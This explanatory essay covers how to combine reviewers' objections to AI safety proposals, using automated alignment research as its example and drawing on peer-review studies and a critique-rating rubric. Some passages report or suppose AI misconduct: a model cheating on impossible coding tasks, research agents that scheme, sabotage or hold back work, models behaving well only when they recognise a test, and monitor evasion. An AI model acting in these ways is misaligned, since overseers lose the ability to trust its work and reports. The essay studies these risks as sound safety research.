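# Combining expert objections to new AI safety proposals

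## What has to be combined when experts criticise a safety proposal

Combining expert objections means turning several reviewers' partial criticisms of one proposal into a single judgment about it. The proposals here are alignment proposals, which are plans or techniques for making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. Some are narrow, such as a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to flatter users. Others are strategies for handling systems more capable than any human. These attract the most disagreement, and their reviewers often disagree with each other as well as with the proposal.

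No single body reviews AI safety proposals. Much of the criticism appears on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong, where researchers post arguments and readers reply in the comments. Grant-makers read applications and choose which to fund. Laboratories circulate drafts among their own staff. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as an internal document at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the acknowledgements in the public version name nineteen people who commented on it. Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publish critiques of whole strategies.

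These reviewers face different decisions. A funder wants to know which of forty applications is best, while a laboratory about to release a model wants to know whether that one model is safe enough. A developer may write a safety case for the second kind of decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case for a chatbot that only answers questions therefore does not cover the same model running unattended with access to a company's servers.

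In most engineering, a test would eventually settle the reviewers' arguments. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that rarely works here. The open question is whether a very capable system would act against its developers when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely create that situation to find out. Researchers use substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody must then judge how far the results apply to the situation that can't be tested.

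The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), accepts that the decisive test is off limits but thinks critics overstate how much this matters. People predict untested behaviour all the time. Before handing Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him with it. But a capable AI might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, which Carlsmith calls a crucial issue. So evidence from today's models bears on future models, but experts disagree about how much.

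### Scores, estimates and objections

A score is a mark on a scale, such as seven out of ten for soundness, and no fact makes it right or wrong. Scores help to rank proposals that compete for the same money, and averaging them is reasonable if the reviewers use the scale in roughly the same way.

An estimate is a number about the world, such as the probability that a proposal works. Averaging reviewers' estimates can help because there is a correct answer, and one reviewer's overestimate may cancel another's underestimate.

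An objection is a stated reason why the proposal would fail. It concerns a particular part of the plan and is either correct or incorrect, and the proposer can answer it or repair the plan. Objections cannot be averaged. If ten reviewers raise the same one, the proposer still has one objection to answer, although the repetition may be some evidence that it is correct.

The difference matters most for a fatal objection, which, if correct, defeats the proposal however good the rest of it is. Suppose ten reviewers read a plan whose only evidence is a test of whether an AI is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing an aim of its own. Nine of them give the plan nine out of ten. The tenth gives it one out of ten, because the test is in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model could infer that it was being tested. (Bowkis and colleagues give this file name as an example of a mistake that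 an AI doing research might make and a human probably would not.) The average score is 8.2, even though the plan has no evidence left if the tenth reviewer is right.

If a fatal objection has probability q of being correct, the proposal works with probability at most 1 − q, however highly experts rate its other parts.

Averaging can go wrong even when reviewers agree on the number. Suppose two reviewers each give a plan a 70% chance of working. The first sees a 30% chance that people will fail to check the work properly, and has not considered sabotage. The second sees a 30% chance of sabotage, and assumes the checking will be done properly. Their average is 70%, but the plan works only if it avoids both failures. If each reviewer is right about the risk they examined and the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It is 70% if the failures always occur together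 and 40% if they never do. Nobody can tell which case applies from the two estimates alone, because they leave out the reviewers' reasons.

### The example: using AI to do alignment research

The example throughout is a real proposal to use AI agents to automate alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

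The supporters' case starts from a shortage of labour. Carlsmith thinks that working out how to safely build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could take a huge amount of work. AI may soon speed up its own development, and if safety work still depends on a few slow humans by then, they will probably not have enough time. He therefore proposes the nearer goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He takes this goal from a 2022 proposal by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who calls such an AI an "alignment MVP", after the software term "minimum viable product".

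Carlsmith argues that building an automated researcher can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as one. Weaker systems that are easier to make safe presumably would too. Anyone who thinks humans could build aligned superintelligence unaided should therefore grant that they could build an automated researcher. The reverse does not follow, because automated researchers may be the only route to aligned superintelligence.

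He also proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using a great deal of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. Experiments can show whether empirical research is any good. The research he calls conceptual consists of overall strategies, theories of how an AI might go wrong, and arguments about what a body of evidence shows. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and he considers humanity's record at that weak. One experiment would test whether physicists from other fields could recover recent results in string theory with the help of a model whose training data excluded those results.

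Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the current version of the case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that over 2025 Claude took over almost all the writing of research code and most of the reading of transcripts. Over about six months that year, successive Claude models also behaved markedly better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misconduct and another judges the result. He calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He expects many small improvements, with safeguards improving alongside the models. He thinks his team could still read and understand what a human-level automated researcher was doing, because this is their own field.

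Part of Carlsmith's plan has since been tested directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For every fault, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison favoured the agents, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores while the humans could not, and because the winning method was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The larger limit is that Chen and colleagues picked these faults partly because public benchmarks already measure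 them, so the result supports the empirical half of Carlsmith's plan but is little evidence about the conceptual half.

### Four objections to it

The objections carry numbers so that later sections can refer to them.

Objection O1 is that people cannot judge alignment research well enough. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He uses a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink, and cannot understand why this is impossible. Wentworth argues that a client this ignorant can neither pick a competent expert nor see when the work has failed, so trial and error never gets started. One reader replied that checking an idea is easier than producing it, and that if this were false, even a person with a correct solution could convince nobody.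 That is a fair reply for much of science, but Carlsmith cites evidence against it in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and its best-known pessimist, observed that people had spent ten years unable to settle whether he or the researcher Paul Christiano was right, although both were honest. Leike also concedes some ground, reporting that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear standard of success and made little progress.

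According to O2, errors in AI-made evidence are shared and go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents are not scheming. Training on human approval still teaches the agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. The agents also share training data and internal parameters, so the same mistake can appear in many papers, and anyone who treats those papers as independent evidence in a safety assessment will be overconfident. O2 can therefore be true even if reviewers are good at judging a single paper. As a warning sign, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They grant that people currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Their prediction is about harder tasks,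 for which there is less evidence.

Objection O3 is that the research agents may themselves be misaligned. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this as a dilemma in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI of merely human ability could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI cleverer than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved it. Carlsmith says that a misaligned agent might, short of seizing power, sabotage its research or hold back good work it could have done. Josh Clymer, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), quotes the dilemma and rejects its premise that the work needs a genius. He thinks it needs agents that people can trust with research tasks of about a year, which then build successors that people can trust with somewhat longer tasks. He says that whether agents turn out to be schemers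 by default could go either way.

Objection O4 is that AI able to do this work may arrive too late, or may speed up dangerous capabilities as much as safety. Unlike the other objections, O4 could be entirely correct even if the technique works. Yudkowsky is again among those who think it may arrive too late, and Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, contrasts his fear that there is not enough time with Leike's step-by-step view. Leike accepts that time could be short once AI research automates itself. Carlsmith discusses both concerns. He warns that doing safety research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, would be extremely dangerous even with good automated researchers. He is less worried about speeding up capabilities, because companies already spend so much on them that safety researchers would add little to the pace.

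Carlsmith raises some version of all four objections and calls failure worryingly plausible. He still wants people to try extremely hard to make the plan succeed, partly because he sees no better alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares share some of the same objections and reject the plan. It is therefore hard to infer an expert's estimate from their objections, or their objections from their estimate.

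### Three readings of "everyone is half right"

Many people approach disputes like this one with the half-right heuristic, the rule of thumb that when experts disagree, each is partly right. It can mean at least three things.

On the midpoint reading, the truth lies between the experts' estimates, a situation that forecasting researchers call bracketing. For example, if one reviewer gives automated alignment research a 10% chance of working and another gives it 70%, the right figure would fall between the two.

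On the partial-weight reading, the person deciding should give every objection some weight, including those that look weak. This is good advice if each objection has a real chance of being correct and that person cannot reliably tell the good ones from the bad.

On the combination reading, each expert correctly identifies a different part of the problem. For example, Wentworth might be right about the human judges, Bowkis and colleagues about the evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares about the agents. This reading works only if the objections concern different parts of the proposal, each is correct about its own part, and all of them can be true together.

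## How far expert reviewers agree, and why they differ

Which of these readings fits a dispute depends on why the reviewers disagree. If one of them misread the proposal, that reviewer is wrong, and the truth does not lie between their views. If each knows something the other doesn't, both may be partly right. So it matters how often experts disagree and what they disagree about.

### Ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

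The most direct evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton. To test whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, they needed to know which proposals human experts prefer, so they recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors after reading records of its earlier encounters with them.

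Four researchers judged each set of three proposals. Working alone, each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each could revise their scores afterwards.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that one researcher had scored differently and checked whether someone from the other pair preferred the same one. They used the other pair because discussion partners may have talked each other into the same view. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time. The table gives the results for proposals that answered the same question, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

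| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. Agreement was 68% on judgments about which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion, but these made up only about one in five.

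Baig and colleagues describe this as a rise from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, but only the second figure is limited to strongly confident judgments. Among strongly confident judgments alone, the rise is from 59% to 68%. That nine-point difference could easily be chance, because the samples are small and the margin of error is about 17 points either way, even if every comparison counts as independent. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident comparisons after discussion, and that person's agreement with the other pair rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six researchers who reported strong confidence at that stage supplied two to eight comparisons each.

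The filter still plausibly picks out real differences between proposals. Agreement was higher again, at 83%, when a strongly confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though that figure rests on 18 comparisons. The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs chosen in this way, most of them proposals that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on it at 77%. That estimate applies to pairs selected for being clear, while a funder also has to decide about unclear ones.

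The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that this came to about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that it was enough for a considered opinion. The complaint is reasonable, and more time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings described below. But peer reviewers elsewhere spend much longer on each proposal and still disagree a great deal.

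### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and looked for the main cause of each disagreement. An AI model, Fable 5, summarised the recordings, drew up the categories and sorted 129 disagreements into them, so the percentages are rough. The right-hand column is an assessment of what could settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What could settle it |
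|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Evidence, usually from an experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Sharing the reference |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Asking the proposer |
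| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

Discussion works well for resolving disagreements caused by misreadings or gaps in knowledge of earlier work, which together make up 26% of the cases. One reviewer can point to the sentence or name the paper, and the other can check it. Disagreements caused by confusing text are harder to resolve, because both reviewers may settle on the same wrong interpretation, and only the proposer knows what the plan was.

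Discussion can show where reviewers' expectations differ, but it rarely settles who is right. Two researchers who disagree about whether a training method will work on larger models can explain their reasons and still disagree, because neither has run the experiment. Many of the objections to automating alignment research rest on predictions that discussion is similarly unlikely to settle. O3 depends partly on whether AI agents will be schemers by default, and O2 partly on whether people will keep catching the agents' errors as the tasks get harder.

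Reviewers can give the same criteria different weights without either being mistaken. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a project that would check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces, because she thought it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another project. By the end they understood each other's reasons, and she had raised her opinion of his choice relative to hers, but each still ranked their original favourite first. Someone choosing between the two projects would have to decide how much novelty matters, even if they knew all the facts about jailbreaks.

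These causes are evidence against the half-right heuristic as a general rule. In the 17% of cases where somebody misread the proposal, that person was judging a plan nobody had proposed. The heuristic fits better where one researcher knew of earlier work and the other had noticed something else, but the coding does not show how often both had a valid point.

### AI models as judges

Nineteen AI models, released between October 2025 and July 2026, also tried to predict the researchers' preferences on the 92 selected pairs. They scored between 41% and 60%, and only the best of them, Fable 5, did narrowly better than chance. It scored 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The models erred partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the research question, although they were instructed to ignore this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy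 by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

Comparing 60% with the researchers' 77% is not quite fair. As a reader pointed out on LessWrong, the human labels came from people who had discussed the proposals, while the models had no discussion. The post's author agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Accuracy here also means agreement with a human preference. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would have lost marks whenever it disagreed with them.

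### Two committees for the same paper

Much larger experiments suggest that the low agreement in *TASTE* isn't peculiar to ten hurried people reading machine-written proposals. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees that didn't see each other's reviews.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs, re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%),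 compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, much as in 2014.

Discussion made little difference to how much the two committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 in the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. On 24 papers, the committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions. Unanimous support from three or four reviewers is therefore weaker evidence for an alignment proposal than it seems, because another three or four might unanimously reject it.

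Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the chairs who had handled the split papers what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in the remaining 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

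That last group matters most for safety proposals, because it includes fatal objections. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. This exception overturned four acceptances, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. So the fatal flaws that anyone noticed explain few of the 203 splits. The proportion could be quite different for alignment strategies, which often depend on a long chain of assumptions, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

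Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak work than at picking the best. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but real one among rejected papers (0.22). Part of the difference may come from accepted papers having a narrower range of scores. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports a similar pattern for grants, with pairs of reviewers agreeing about whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Some of that gap is to be expected, since two reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same one. Still, a funder with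 forty safety proposals can probably trust the panel more to remove the weakest than to pick the best.

### Grant panels

Grant applications resemble alignment proposals more closely than finished papers do, because reviewers must judge work that nobody has done yet. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) organised 42 experienced grant reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) into four mock panels, which scored cancer research applications from the same set of 25. Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but moved the panels further apart from one another.

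*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement in Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion, 0.67 within panels after discussion, and −0.05 between panels after discussion. A safety team that reaches consensus in a meeting may therefore have settled on a view that another team reading the same proposal would not share. For the same reason, agreement with outsiders, as in *TASTE*, is a better test than agreement among the people in the meeting.

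*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) is a further analysis of the same 25 applications, comparing the scores and written critiques of 43 individual reviewers. It found no agreement in either, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. But the reviewers had the hard task of distinguishing among good applications, since NIH had funded sixteen at the first attempt and the other nine after resubmission. Agreement would probably have been higher if the set had included some very poor ones.

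The same research group noticed that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed from one another in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). Two reviewers could therefore list the same three weaknesses and give a 2 and a 5. Anyone who sees only the scores will think they disagree about the proposal, when they actually disagree about what score three weaknesses deserve.

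*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders and found that little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being harsher than others. Adjusting every score for the reviewer's general harshness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application, or to one reviewer's reaction to one application.

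The model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the 2014 NeurIPS scores points the same way. It divides each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general harshness + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General harshness therefore accounts for about 9% of the total variance, and the other two parts for about 46% each. With harshness removed, about half of the remaining variance comes from opinions that the other reviewers don't share.

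In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen by the funder for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that specialists see more of the issues on which informed people differ, and note that specialists may also have received the most complex applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Both effects are small, but they suggest that an organiser who wants agreement should give reviewers more time before looking for more eminent ones.

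### Novel proposals

New safety proposals are often novel by design, and novelty seems to lower reviewers' scores. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a grant competition at a research university, which made it unlikely that novel proposals had simply gone to harsher evaluators. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also scored proposals close to their own field lower, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

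Seeing other people's scores may add to the penalty. In field experiments at two grant competitions, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues showed evaluators scores higher or lower than their own, then let them revise. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. If reviewers of a safety proposal behave the same way, showing them each other's scores will tend to lower the average, even when optimists and pessimists start equally far from the middle.

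Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. A correct fatal objection should lower a reviewer's estimate however much the others liked the plan. But a reviewer who moves towards a colleague's score of 2 without asking for the reason may be moving towards a misreading of the plan. Sharing reasons along with scores is safer, because reviewers can then check whether the scores are justified.

The researchers in *TASTE* tended to prefer the proposal in each pair that five AI models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. They also tended to prefer the one the models considered harder to complete. The preference for novelty may not carry over to a new alignment strategy, because the instructions told the researchers to mark down ideas that added nothing to widely known published work, and all the proposals were for short experiments in fairly established areas. A researcher who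 likes an unusual four-month experiment may be much more cautious about an unusual plan for controlling a superintelligent system.

### Noise or different knowledge

Low agreement has different implications depending on its source. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the proposal's true merit plus a random error, and that the errors are independent. Averaging n reviewers then divides the variance of the error by n. If r is the share of the variation in single scores that comes from real differences between proposals, the corresponding share for an average of n reviewers is

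nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the Norwegian data, the reliability of a single reviewer's score (r) was between 0.18 and 0.29. For the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good, each application would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers. The funders used three to five. Few alignment proposals receive even that many careful independent reviews, so their average scores are probably very noisy.

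The formula can mislead because it treats everything that reviewers don't share as error. If one reviewer knows that an earlier attempt at the method failed, that knowledge appears in the data as an unusually low score, and averaging pulls it towards the scores of reviewers who hadn't heard of the attempt. In *TASTE*, averaging can reduce the error from misreadings, but it would dilute the knowledge behind the 9% of disagreements that were about earlier work. When reviewers weigh novelty differently, averaging their scores produces a compromise that none of them may hold.

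Using their own data, Baig and colleagues averaged each strongly confident score from before the discussion with the discussion partner's score. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging and 68% after the partners had talked. Averaging should have helped if the partners' differences were pure noise. The averaged group had only 44 comparisons, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that people learned something from each other's reasons that the scores did not contain.

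High agreement among reviewers would not show that their judgments are correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Safety researchers who read the same forums and trained in the same few programmes may likewise agree because they share an assumption. If that assumption is wrong, averaging their judgments would not remove the error.

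Reviewers can also appear to disagree when they have only noticed different things. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript, and reviewers found two of them on average. If two reviewers work independently, each finds two of the eight, and all eight are equally easy to spot, the chance that their reports have no weakness in common is 15/28, or about 54%. In that case all four objections are correct, so the combination reading is right, and combining the reports means putting all four on one list.

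## Recording objections and estimating the ones nobody found

Listing the flaws is simple when an experimenter planted them. Real critiques mix several complaints in one paragraph, and two people may describe the same flaw in different words. Before combining the critiques, someone has to split each one into separate objections, merge the duplicates, link each objection to the claim it attacks, and rate it.

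### From free text to a list

Suppose a reviewer writes this about the plan to automate alignment research: "Nobody will be able to tell good work from bad, the agents will all make the same mistakes because they share their training, and superintelligence will get here first anyway." The sentence contains three objections, O1, O2 and O4. A single rating would mean little, because the proposer might have a good answer to one and none to the others.

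A second reviewer objects that human checkers will approve anything that looks professional. One way to decide whether this objection is new is to ask whether the same fix would resolve it and one already recorded. Better checkers would resolve both this objection and O1, so the two can merge. They would not fully resolve O2, which can hold even when people judge individual papers well, so O2 keeps its own line.

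Objections that are serious only in combination should not be split. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because either the human reviewers or an automatic monitor would catch any sabotage. An objection to just the reviewers or just the monitor does little to weaken this argument, but the two together defeat it. Listing them separately would make a fatal objection look like two minor ones.

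The list also needs to show which claim each objection attacks. O1 is a serious objection to the claim that automated alignment research will work. It is a much weaker objection to Carlsmith's claim that people should try hard to make it work, since he raises O1 himself and already treats failure as plausible. (Safety cases handle this more formally, by attaching doubts called defeaters to particular claims.)

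### Rating an objection

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide a detailed rubric for the last step in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs short texts defending a position with critiques, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They assume that people can often judge an argument even when nobody can settle the question it addresses. Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

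| Mark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements are true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
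| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

An objection's centrality is roughly the fraction by which it would lower the probability of a position's conclusion if it succeeded. Suppose a position includes two independent claims, X and Y, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough to establish the conclusion Z. Then Z has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X reduces that to 50%, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 1/3.

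A critique can be entirely correct and still be nearly useless because it concerns a trivial detail. Conversely, a critique with nine bad arguments and one that refutes the position loses marks for correctness but keeps full marks for centrality and strength. That rule suits safety reviews, since a reviewer who is wrong about most things may still have found the fatal objection. Appeals to authority get no marks for strength, so "most experts reject this" counts only if it comes with a reason.

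Cooper and colleagues tell raters to give a high score to a critique that finds a loophole in an alignment technique, even if the loophole has an obvious patch. A critique rated 0.9 could therefore describe a flaw that takes an afternoon to fix, so a list of objections for a funder or laboratory should have a separate column for whether a fix exists.

### Why centrality is multiplied by strength

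Raters often cannot tell whether an objection is a weak attack on something important or a successful attack on something minor. Suppose a critic says a plan is unacceptable because it lacks a formal proof of safety, which is true, but the plan doesn't really need one. One rater might treat the whole plan as the target and give centrality 1 and strength 0.1. Another might treat the missing proof as the target and give centrality 0.1 and strength 1. The product is 0.1 in both cases, so they agree about how much damage the objection does. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to resolve disagreements about either mark alone.

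One of their examples shows this. The position text recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and one of its arguments is that voters can be honest without thinking strategically. The critique describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she does better by voting for A alone, so she has to think strategically. Four people rated the critique.

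| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Finnveden and Nguyen differ by 0.39 on strength, but their products differ by less than 0.05. Finnveden apparently saw a nearly complete refutation of a small part of the case, and Nguyen a partial refutation of a larger part. Oesterheld's product, however, is still well below the others.

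The product can be read as a loss of confidence. A product of 0.3 means that someone who had fully accepted the position should now be about 70% confident in it. For an objection with centrality 1, strength plays the same role as q, the probability that a fatal objection is correct, and the remaining confidence is again 1 − q. The products of different objections can't just be added up, because two objections may overlap, or may weaken the position only in combination, as in the example of the human reviewers and the monitor.

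### How far the raters agree

LMCA has grown since the 2025 paper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in August 2026 as 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and each critique has about one and a half ratings on average, so LMCA is largely one careful person's judgment with checks by others.

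The 2025 paper has the most detail on those checks. Oesterheld and Cooper rated the same 209 critiques. On a weighted measure that combines all the marks, his differed from her first marks by 0.139 on average. The marks from GPT-5, the best AI model of the time, differed from hers by 0.208.

In a closer test, four to six people independently rated up to 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps between ratings shrank to 0.3 or less, and only three stayed large. In one case, raters with opposite views about the conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which supports rating objections instead of verdicts. But agreement after hours of discussion is weak evidence that other raters would agree, as the NIH grant panels showed.

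Most of the large initial gaps between raters came from different interpretations of the texts, or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. One gap that remained was over a critique of a proposal to force every residential district to match the country's ethnic mix. The critique said that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the proposer would already have considered this. The same problem will often arise with critiques of alignment proposals, because many proposers, like Carlsmith, list the main objections themselves.

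### AI models as raters

If AI models could apply the rubric reliably, a laboratory could use them to rate thousands of objections. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A perfect rater would score about 85, because the experts' marks are noisy.

According to Cooper and colleagues, the best models were still well below that ceiling in August 2026. Their Conceptual Reasoning Index gives LMCA a weight of 60%. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent and a set of decision theory questions. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA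 ceiling around August 2027.

A rater that does fairly well on average can still make dangerous mistakes. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes tests of a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on critiques that the human expert had marked at 0.1 or below. The model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 bad critiques written by AI, but only 10% of the 42 written by people. It may have given high marks for fluent prose rather than good argument. Part of the gap could also arise because LMCA was deliberately built to include some AI-written critiques that AI judges had rated too highly. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of the bad critiques 0.9 or more. This fault therefore seems fairly easy to correct, at least on critiques similar to those in the training data.

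### Critique contests

AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, has run contests for the best critiques. In the December 2023 contest, entrants criticised published methods. Several judges commented on each critique and scored it without knowing who had written it, and their scores often differed.

One entry was about a method that trains a stronger model on a weaker model's answers. Ramana Kumar gave it 9/10 for accuracy, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie 7/10 and an anonymous judge 4/10. Soares gave it 2/10 overall. He thought it was wrong about one of the experiments, but he mainly complained that it was superficial and ignored whether the method would help with AI that could kill everyone. In LMCA's terms, he was mostly marking it down for centrality while the other judges were marking correctness, so an average of their marks would mix the two. Soares slightly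 preferred a rival critique about AI that learns to flatter its supervisor, though Segerie and the anonymous judge had both marked that one as less accurate.

Some contestants also rated, from 0 to 100, how important their critique would be if true. One gave 30 to an objection about game theory, and another gave 90 to the worry that the written principles used to train a model may be too vague. These ratings are close to centrality marks, but critics have a reason to rate their own objections highly, so an independent rater would be a better source.

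### Builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, organised its criticism as a game between two roles. ARC was trying to work out how to make an AI report what it knows, even when people can't check. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief fools the cameras, the AI may know the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen believe it is still there.

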